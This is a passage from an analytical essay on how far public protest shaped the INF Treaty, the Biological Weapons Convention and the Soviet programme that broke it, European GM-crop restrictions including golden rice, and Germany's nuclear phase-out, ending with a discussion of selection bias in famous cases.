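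Gorbachev's private remarks to colleagues are better evidence. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he had refused to settle anything on missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on SDI. On February 26, 1987, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed dropping that condition for medium-range missiles. According to notes of the meeting in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, argued that giving up the missiles would not weaken Soviet defenses and would "win a lot in public opinion". Gorbachev agreed and said the announcement would be "our response to public opinion".

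Wittner quotes this last remark as evidence of the movement's influence, but the rest of the discussion complicates his reading. The Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing after an eighteen-month pause, and Gorbachev wanted to offset the bad publicity. He also wanted the Pershings out of Europe. At one point he argued for keeping the SS-20s in the package to delay SDI. The Politburo did care about Western public opinion, largely because it hoped to use it against Washington, but it also cared about the American missiles.

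Gorbachev had now accepted something close to Reagan's proposal. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she had gone along with the zero option only because she thought the Soviets would never agree to it. Shultz thought backing out after defending it for years would be "political dynamite". Reagan signed the treaty in December, over the objections of many conservatives.

If the Soviet leaders of the early 1980s had stayed in power, there would probably have been no INF Treaty by 1987, since four years of protest and rearmament had not changed their position. The American deployment mattered too, because without it the Soviets would have had much less reason to destroy their SS-20s. If European protesters had kept the American missiles out, the Soviet ones might have stayed.

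The protests mainly help explain why the treaty abolished these missiles instead of limiting them. NATO had promised to negotiate before the marches began, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since 1945, so some agreement was possible without public pressure. But the State Department preferred a plan that let each side keep up to 100 launchers. Reagan chose to eliminate them all, partly because that was easier to explain to angry Europeans. The final agreement went much further than most of the officials involved had wanted.

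### How the treaty held and ended

Medium-range missiles were a small part of the two arsenals, but the INF Treaty was the first to make the superpowers destroy existing nuclear missiles. By Wallis's count, the Soviets agreed to give up 1,752 and the Americans 859. Inspectors from each country watched the other's missiles being destroyed, and the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes this as a breakthrough in verification. A total ban is also easier to check than a limit, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation.

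The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. By then both countries also resented that the treaty did not bind China. The agreement had been self-enforcing while each side wanted the other's missiles gone more than it wanted its own. When that changed, there were no inspections or mass protests to help sustain it.

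The freeze campaign's allies had longer-lasting success with nuclear testing. They spent years asking Congress to cut off money for tests, and Congress suspended American testing in 1992. The Soviet Union had already stopped, partly because of a protest movement there.

### Kazakhstan and Sweden

The Soviet Union exploded hundreds of nuclear devices near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. In February 1989, after radioactive gas leaked from an underground test, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov called on television for an end to testing there. He named the movement he founded Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with people living near the American test site. The authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991 and later acknowledged that the protests had been key to the decision.

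The evidence that protest changed policy is stronger here than in the American case, because officials abandoned most of their test schedule within months. The protesters could also point to a nearby source of harm, whereas the freeze campaign was warning about a war that had not happened. But they needed a government that would tolerate them. Gorbachev had loosened controls on speech and had already suspended testing once. Ten years earlier, the police would probably have broken up the movement at its first meeting.

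The protests had less influence on Kazakhstan's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. Nazarbayev suggested in 1992 that the country might remain a nuclear power for a while, partly out of fear of Russia. American diplomats pressed him to disarm, and the United States paid to remove and destroy the weapons, which were gone by 1995.

Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program before building a bomb. It started work in the 1940s and had the necessary skills by the late 1950s, when most Swedes and many leaders of the governing Social Democrats favored going ahead. Opponents, including the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, helped turn opinion against the bomb over the following decade. The Social Democrats put off the decision because choosing to build might have split the party. Sweden formally abandoned the program in 1968.

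Sweden also had self-interested reasons not to build the bomb. A few Swedish bombs would have done little to deter the Soviet Union and might have made Sweden a target. They would also have taken money from the army and the welfare state. Sweden might well have reached the same decision without any protest. The activists most plausibly contributed by making an early decision to build too politically damaging for the governing party, and strategic doubts grew during the delay.

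### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

Wittner gives ordinary people much of the credit for restraining the arms race and preventing nuclear war, which is a much larger claim than that protest shaped some treaties. Judging whether they helped prevent nuclear war requires knowing why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The three main explanations have very different implications for what happens by default.

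Many strategists credit deterrence with preventing nuclear war. If each side can still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, neither gains by attacking. Restraint is then in each state's own interest and needs no agreement or protest. If this explanation is complete, the default outcome is fairly safe between rivals with secure arsenals. A campaign against nuclear weapons could then also do harm by leaving one side unable to retaliate.

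Deterrence does not easily explain why nuclear states have not used their weapons against enemies that had none. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although both lost. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that antinuclear movements helped to create a moral taboo against using the weapons. Some of her evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo. In 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged colleagues to break down the "false distinction" between atomic bombs and other weapons.

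There were also reasons for restraint in these wars besides the taboo. Generals had trouble finding suitable targets, allies objected, and Washington worried about how Moscow or Beijing would respond. But if the taboo mattered even somewhat, today's default outcome depends on what activists and diplomats did decades ago, and that outcome could get worse if people stop defending the taboo. Cortright thinks the taboo has already weakened, citing Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine.

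The third explanation is luck. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. If he had guessed wrong, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to launch, less than four weeks after the Soviet air force shot down the Korean airliner.

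Eighty-one years without nuclear war do not prove that the danger was always small. If the chance of war were the same every year, p, the chance of avoiding war for 81 years would be (1 − p)^81.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 4% | 4% |

The absence of nuclear war so far makes a yearly risk of 4 percent unlikely, but it fits a risk of 1 percent quite well. At that rate, a nuclear war in the next 70 years would be more likely than not. The real risk has certainly varied, and was probably much higher in 1962 and 1983 than in 1995.

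The three explanations are compatible. Deterrence can make a deliberate attack irrational and still leave the world at risk from false alarms, and a taboo can make an officer or a president slower to believe a false alarm. If accidents are a large part of the danger, the strongest argument that protest reduced the risk of war is that it helped give decision-makers more time. Gassert and colleagues report that NATO put the Pershing II's flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, but Soviet radar would have needed about 10 of those minutes to confirm a launch. The 1987 treaty removed those missiles, which gave any later officer in Petrov's position more time to assess a warning.

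## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon but, unlike the INF Treaty, has never had inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, without asking for anything in return, when it signed the convention in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

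### Why the United States gave up its weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing and producing biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research.

Much of the public anger before this decision was about chemicals. American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and the herbicide Agent Orange. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Utah near a site where the Army had been testing nerve gas, and the Army at first denied responsibility. Critics attacked chemical and biological weapons together, and in May 1969 the new administration ordered a review of both.

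Scientists had started lobbying earlier. About 5,000 of them signed a petition to President Johnson, which is now in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* and related collections. The archive holds the papers of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who also circulated arguments privately in 1969 and 1970. He knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, which gave him better access than most campaigners have.

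Officials had their own reasons to listen. Germ weapons act slowly and are hard to control, and a country with nuclear weapons already had a way to deter attacks. But military doubts cannot be the whole explanation, because secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a large scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By giving up the weapons, Nixon could persuade other governments that they were not worth having. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, agrees that Nixon's announcement left a false impression that the American program had failed.

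Nixon's choice of which weapons to keep also suggests self-interest, since the ones he gave up most completely were ones American forces were not using. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, told officials to stop using "chemical and biological warfare" as a single term. The distinction allowed him to renounce biological weapons while keeping chemical ones. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he ended the use of defoliants in Vietnam in 1970 but let the Army go on using tear gas, with restrictions.

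Public pressure probably explains why the government reviewed its policy in 1969, and self-interest explains most of the result. Nixon is unlikely to have given up germ weapons because a chemical had killed sheep if he had thought the weapons essential. Without the protests and lobbying, though, the program might have continued for years, since few people outside the government expected him to cancel it.

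### What the convention forbids

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in war.

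Whether an activity is legal depends mostly on its purpose. A laboratory may keep dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in amounts that such work justifies. The convention does not list forbidden microbes, set maximum amounts, or define where protective research ends and weapons development begins. This wording keeps the ban from going out of date as biology advances, but it leaves a lot of room for dispute about what is allowed.

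The British draft would have banned research on the weapons and allowed inspections. Milton Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This weakness mattered less to the United States than it would have in a nuclear treaty, because it had already decided it could do without biological weapons.

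### The secret program and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet program began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the ban, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. By Leitenberg's account, the program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and a new organization called Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At least seven or eight of the facilities were reserve factories that could begin large-scale production within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

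Western governments noticed little of the Soviet programme. Davis writes that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets for studying biological weapons, and that a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous" in 1979. The ban may have added to this complacency by making the problem look settled.

In April 1979, anthrax killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. When the United States asked in March 1980 whether the outbreak pointed to a breach of the convention, they repeated the story, and the news agency Tass published an article called "A Germ of Lying". According to the National Security Archive, the article accused Washington of trying to step up the arms race. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the authorities refused to let independent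 scientists investigate.

Anthrax occurred naturally in the area, so the story could have been true. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some American allies and independent experts had thought the evidence against Moscow was weak. Meselson, who had campaigned for the American renunciation, also found the Soviet account plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. By June of that year, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that military researchers caused the outbreak.

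Western governments had learned the scale of the programme from the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors then pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had agreed to inspections of his missiles in 1987, repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev was politically weak at the time and that his military officials habitually lied to him.

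Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to end it, but he left in place the officers who had run it. That September, Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to American and British visitors. Talks on the details lasted from 1993 to 1996 and failed. Foreign aid achieved more. American and European programs that paid to convert the civilian sites also gave outsiders access to them, but the three main military sites stayed closed.

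### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Soviet leaders may have broken the convention because they thought the United States was breaking it too. A Los Angeles Times profile of the former Biopreparat official Ken Alibek (2007) reports that the Soviets assumed the American program had continued. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas contend in their history of the Soviet program that officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because of this false belief.

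American agencies had encouraged the Soviet programme. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Other parts of the government learned of this in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the operation "a horrendous mistake".

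Nobody has shown that the deception changed Soviet policy. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 contain no reference to it, though papers from 1971 would be a better test. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was taking place. The Soviet program was also four decades old by 1969 and had begun when no other country had one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or against whom it would have used them.

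To see why the motive matters, suppose a state has signed the ban and does not know whether its rival is cheating. For illustration, suppose also that the drawbacks of a secret programme, including the risk of exposure, total 2.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0 | −10 |
| State cheats | −2 | −5 |

This state would rather comply if its rival does, but its worst outcome is to be the only one without the weapon. If it thinks its rival is cheating with probability p, its expected payoff is −10p from complying and −2 − 3p from cheating. It therefore complies only if p is below two-sevenths (about 29 percent). The ban is self-enforcing, like the ozone treaty, only while suspicion stays below that level.

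Now suppose the state's nuclear weapons already deter a germ attack, so a biological arsenal adds nothing. Cheating then lowers its payoff by 2 whatever the rival does (to −2 if the rival complies and −12 if it cheats), so the state complies even if it is certain the rival is cheating. The United States after 1969 was close to this position. A third kind of state wants the weapon for its own sake. It gains 2 by cheating against an honest rival, and it cheats however much or little it suspects the rival.

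The surviving evidence fits both a suspicious Soviet Union and one that simply wanted the weapons. Inspections could have helped in either case. If they raised the expected penalty for cheating by 4, a suspicious state would comply as long as it put the chance that its rival was cheating below 86 percent, and results showing that its rival complied would also lower its suspicion. Something like this happened to Alibek, but only when the convention was almost twenty years old. He visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and later wrote that the trip convinced him there was no American program. He moved to the United States the following year, so he had some reason to portray the country favorably.

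### Inspecting laboratories that also make medicine

A dangerous microbe in a freezer does not prove a violation the way a single banned missile does, because vaccine researchers need such microbes too. Much of the equipment in a weapons plant is also used in pharmaceutical plants, and the same staff could work in either. Inspectors therefore have to judge what people intend to do with the technology, which is also a problem in checking agreements on AI.

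The Soviet program exploited this overlap. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. Even defensive work can look offensive, because researchers may need to study a weapon to protect people against it.

Members of the convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have required them to make declarations and allow visits to facilities. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped because they ran by consensus. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger secret biodefense work and American companies' trade secrets. That September, journalists revealed American biodefense projects that some arms control experts thought broke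 the convention or came close to breaking it.

Mahley had a point about determined cheats, since nobody could be sure that a few visits would have exposed the Soviet program. But the alternative was no inspection, and a visit can be useful without producing proof. A government planning to cheat would have to prepare a cover story for every site and worry about what its staff might say. Turning inspectors away would draw attention to the site. It is hard to say whether these benefits would have justified the burden on honest laboratories, because the protocol never took effect.

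### The talks in 2026

In 2022 member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the meetings, reported that delegates had agreed on about half of a draft report by December 2025. By the end of the August 2026 session they had agreed on 93.5 percent, counting informal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

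The verification paragraphs were nearly complete, but they mostly settle what future talks on verification should cover and would not provide for any inspections. Any delegation can still block the report, and a state that has accepted one paragraph may withdraw its consent if the whole text fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and records that the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep control of their exports.

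The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement. The group's last scheduled session opened on December 7. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance and that AI was making the means to develop such weapons easier to obtain. A conference of all members is due to consider the group's recommendations in 2027, and the next is not until 2032.

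Members can voluntarily report on their laboratories and biodefense programs. A record 117 of the nearly 190 did so in 2025, but nobody checks whether the reports are true.

### Does a ban without inspectors do any good?

Supporters of the convention reply that few states have ever had biological weapons programs and that no state defends having one. CBW Events says the convention played a major part in keeping the weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared.

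The small number of programmes is weak evidence that the treaty worked. If most governments saw little use for germ weapons, few would have built them with or without a treaty. The United States renounced biological weapons more than two years before the convention, so the convention did not cause that decision. Signing did not guarantee restraint either, since Iraq signed in 1972 and later built a programme, although it did not ratify until 1991.

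How governments talk about biological weapons is somewhat better evidence of a taboo. From 1949 to 1988 the Soviet Union falsely accused the United States of using them, which made sense only if audiences found such weapons repugnant. The accusations began long before the convention, so the treaty strengthened an existing taboo instead of creating one. The secrecy of the Soviet program is weaker evidence, because states also hide weapons to surprise an enemy. Russia has gone back to denying that the program existed, even though Yeltsin admitted it and historians have described it in detail.

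The ban also gave other governments grounds to object. Without it, the expanded Soviet program would have been legal, and Britain and the United States would have had a much weaker case when they demanded in 1990 that Gorbachev close it. Their pressure led to an admission and, together with foreign money, opened the civilian sites but never the main military ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says considerable uncertainty remains about how much of the program Russia has dismantled.

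## European protest against genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops had customers and open defenders, whereas biological weapons had no customers and few open defenders when governments banned them. Breeders make GM crops by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant to give it a trait such as resistance to insects. In the late 1990s, European campaigners kept most GM crops out of the continent's fields and shops, against the wishes of the seed industry and the American government. However, most of the evidence suggests that the crops were not dangerous enough to justify the effort.

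### How a minor issue became a major one

Green parties and environmental groups in Germany and Britain had questioned the safety of genetic engineering since the 1980s, with little effect. Few Europeans had heard of the technology, and Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990.

In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first American shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Mad cow disease and Dolly had nothing to do with GM food, but shoppers had learned to distrust official assurances about what they ate, and newspapers began to cover GM crops more often and more critically. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece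 and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

Campaigners made good use of the attention, with protests far smaller than the New York rally for a nuclear freeze. They blocked ships carrying GM crops, undressed at the World Food Summit in Rome, and dressed as superheroes to occupy offices of Monsanto, the best-known seller of GM seed. Other activists destroyed field trials, often in secret, to make research more expensive. The number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops that nobody would buy.

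### From shoppers to supermarkets to law

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, handed out leaflets to supermarket customers and pressed the chains to drop GM ingredients. The chains had little reason to resist, because these ingredients saved them almost nothing and worried customers could shop elsewhere. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. This made its rivals look careless, and by the spring of 1999 other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers had done the same.

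Austria and Luxembourg had already banned a GM maize in 1997, soon after the European Union approved it. Green parties held office in several countries, and farmers, churches and consumer groups also opposed the crops. The supermarkets' decisions reinforced this opposition by showing ministers that a ban would please voters without taking away anything shoppers wanted.

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. EU ministers then had 87 votes, weighted roughly by population, and an approval needed 62. These five countries held 30, which left 57 for the other countries. The European Commission could legally have broken the deadlock by approving crops itself, but chose not to. The EU authorized no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although it never passed a law to stop approvals.

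Companies disliked following different rules in each country, so many came to support a common European law, much as American aerosol makers had come to prefer one federal rule on CFCs. Because the strictest countries could block a weak law, the common rules ended up close to theirs. The common rules required a risk assessment for every GM crop, records that traced it through the food chain, and labels on food.

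Campaigners won all this against a rich industry. Worldwide sales of GM seed had grown from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then approvals had resumed, but European farmers still had little interest in GM crops. In 2018 they planted about 100,000 hectares, while American farmers planted about 75 million.

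The American figure is a rough guide to the default outcome, since the same companies offered similar crops on both sides of the Atlantic. The comparison probably exaggerates what the campaign achieved, because mad cow disease would have made Europeans more cautious even without an organized campaign. But it was campaigners who connected the disease to a boycott of soybeans, and they knew which supermarkets and ministers to press.

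### Why injustice mobilized people better than risk

Protesters called GM food "Frankenfood" and the seed company Monsanto "Monsatan". They warned about poisonous food and damaged ecosystems, but had more success with the complaint that a few foreign companies were imposing a risk on everyone else for their own profit. American exporters mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, so European shoppers could not tell which they were eating. The first GM crops saved farmers money but offered shoppers no benefit.

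The best example is "Terminator" seed, which was never sold. In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a method for making crops produce sterile seeds, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. Opponents named the method "Terminator" and objected mainly that it would give companies power over farmers, whether or not the food was safe to eat. Monsanto, which was trying to buy the seed company, promised in October 1999 not to use the method.

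The sociologist William Gamson wrote that abstract arguments about indirect and future effects "will not forge the emotional linkage" that moves people to act. Judging a claim that a crop has a small chance of causing harm requires weighing technical evidence, which people can reasonably leave to experts. But people need no expertise to be angry when they hear that a company has taken away a choice, and they know whom to blame and what to demand.

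A survey across Europe in 1996 points the same way. George Gaskell and colleagues reported in *Nature* the following year that people would accept some risk from biotechnology if they thought it useful, but that those with moral doubts opposed it however they judged the risk. The survey measured opinions and did not test which leaflets worked, and the fear of mad cow disease was certainly a fear of risk. Still, the finding helps explain why reassuring studies changed so few minds, since showing that a risk is small does not weaken an objection that doesn't depend on its size.

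### Were the crops dangerous?

In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded, including more than 130 projects by over 500 independent groups. It concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about eating approved crops in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), after reviewing more than 900 studies. They also compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and Western Europe, where they had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and other diseases showed no difference that GM food could explain.

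These findings apply to crops that regulators had approved, so they do not prove that regulation was unnecessary. In the 1990s a company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed, then abandoned the project when tests showed that the beans could trigger nut allergies. The company had good commercial reasons to drop the beans, but rules requiring such tests also protect people from less careful firms.

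Critics have a stronger case about ecology than about health. Farmers who sprayed the same weedkiller every year on crops designed to survive it bred weeds that also survived it, and the National Academies called this a major agricultural problem. This resistance is costly but far from a catastrophe, and it is a familiar result of relying on one chemical.

The complaint about corporate control is also partly right, since three firms held about half of the GM seed market in the late 1990s. But the rules campaigners won made the problem worse in one respect. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) reports that taking a GM crop through European approval often costs several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford.

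The appeal to precaution is harder to answer with data. Its supporters argue that a living crop may spread and become impossible to remove, so society should wait even if no study has found harm. However, waiting can also do irreversible harm, so a rule against every action that might end badly would also forbid waiting.

### What delay cost: golden rice

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors meant the rice for poor countries in Asia and announced a prototype in 2000.

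Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. The health benefits easily exceeded the cost of introducing the rice, so only some further perceived cost, such as political trouble, could justify waiting. The two economists calculated that the Indian government must have put this cost at $199 million a year or more, and they treat that figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

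That interpretation assumes the rice would have been available from 2002. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, dispute this in *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, published in The Conversation. The prototype contained far too little beta-carotene, and breeders solved that problem only in 2005. They then chose a version whose inserted genes lowered the yield, and had to start again with another. Field trials did not show adequate growth until 2017. Malnourished children may also absorb little of the beta-carotene, because their diets contain hardly any fat. Meanwhile, the Philippines halved vitamin A deficiency among children with ordinary nutrition programs.

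Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation caused some of the technical delay. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, and each approval is expensive, so breeders worked on one version at a time instead of testing several at once. Wesseler and Zilberman studied India because its vitamin A deficiency was severe and no other remedy was close to solving it. A staff member at the institute that bred the rice told AgWeb, in *Golden Rice Separates Reason, Radicalism*, that both the breeding and the time spent answering activists had slowed the work.

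The estimate of 1.4 million is therefore best read as an upper limit. If no rules could have made the rice ready before 2017, the opposition caused none of India's losses in the decade the estimate covers. But if looser rules would have let breeders discard the faulty version early, the opposition delayed the rice for some of those years.

Opponents' responsibility is much clearer after 2021, when the Philippines issued a permit to grow golden rice commercially. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also cleared it, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit at the request of Greenpeace and Masipag, a local farmers' and scientists' group, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the rice's effects on the environment. SEARICE (2024), another campaign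 group, called the ruling a victory for farmers and food sovereignty. The country's national science academy called the delay unnecessary.

The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). By then Filipino farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of GM corn, so the campaign had stopped a crop designed for malnourished children while a commercial one spread. The industry also applies pressure. According to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), that pro-biotechnology group and an industry association held a two-day event on GM crops in the fall of 2026 for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court.

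### Europe's new rules for gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, usually without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM law covered such plants. On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted looser rules for many of these plants, which entered into force in July. The European Commission says the new rules will apply from July 17, 2028, and that gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then.

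The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Those with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GM requirements. Their seed bags must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorization and full labeling, and individual countries may ban their cultivation. The same rules will apply to any plant edited to survive weedkiller or produce an insecticide, the main traits of the first GM crops. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

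Opponents have taken the matter back to court. A coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses is challenging the regulation before the European Court of Justice (GMWatch, *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*). The coalition argues that the lightly regulated plants will contaminate other crops and that patents on them will concentrate the seed market. In Britain, which has its own law, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government acted unlawfully when it dropped labeling and tracing for gene-edited plants.

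### Germany's nuclear power stations

Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and in 2002 a government that included the Greens passed a law to phase it out. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel quickly took the oldest German reactors offline. About 250,000 people marched against nuclear power, and a coalition led by the Greens won a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

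The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power stations would have run without the 2011 closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which still far exceeded their estimate of the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

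The death toll seems plausible on a rough check. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. German nuclear output fell by about 40 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2012, so replacing it all with coal power would have caused about 1,000 deaths. The true figure would be lower if German coal plants were cleaner than average, or if much of the imported electricity came from cleaner sources.

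Defenders of the phase-out dispute what would have happened without it. Renewable power has since grown by more than nuclear power shrank, and Germany burned much less coal in 2023 than in 2010. If closing the reactors helped win political support for renewables, keeping them open might have meant fewer wind farms. This may be partly true, but Germany could have closed coal plants first and kept its reactors while it built the wind farms. Defenders also point out that a rare nuclear accident could do enormous harm, which estimates based on past accidents may understate. But those estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor to justify replacing nuclear power with coal.

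### True and false alarms

The boycott of CFC sprays worked in much the same way as the campaign against GM crops. Both began without direct evidence of harm, so the CFC boycott could easily have been a false alarm. But it was based on a proposed chemical process that other scientists tested and confirmed. Decades of tests did not confirm the fears about GM food, but most of the restrictions stayed.

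Protesters can therefore stop a technology without averting a catastrophe. A boycott or a march can defeat a harmless product as easily as a deadly one, and the size of the crowd is not evidence of whether the product is dangerous.

Campaigns against new technologies can do more good than harm even when some are false alarms. Suppose campaigns stop ten technologies, each of which would have brought benefits of 5, and one of which would also have caused harm of 100. The campaigns prevent harm of 100 and forgo benefits of 50. If the dangerous technology would have caused harm of only 30, the public would have been better off without any of the campaigns. Mistaken campaigns do less damage when governments can reverse the resulting policies, but the EU took until 2026 to loosen its rules even for gene-edited plants, and Germany is already demolishing its nuclear reactors.

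## Studies that compare many protests, treaties and warning events

The boycott of CFC sprays, the nuclear freeze and the campaign against GM crops are famous partly because changes followed them. Few historians write about campaigns that collected some signatures and dissolved. Suppose 200 campaigns try to stop a technology and 20 succeed. If people remember 15 of the successes but only 9 of the 180 failures, anyone who studies only the remembered cases will find a success rate of 63 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

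People also forget dangers that never led to disaster. When a company dropped its soybeans because they could trigger nut allergies, there was no disaster or protest to study. Famous cases therefore leave out many failures of collective action and many successes of ordinary incentives, and both omissions make collective action look more important than it is.

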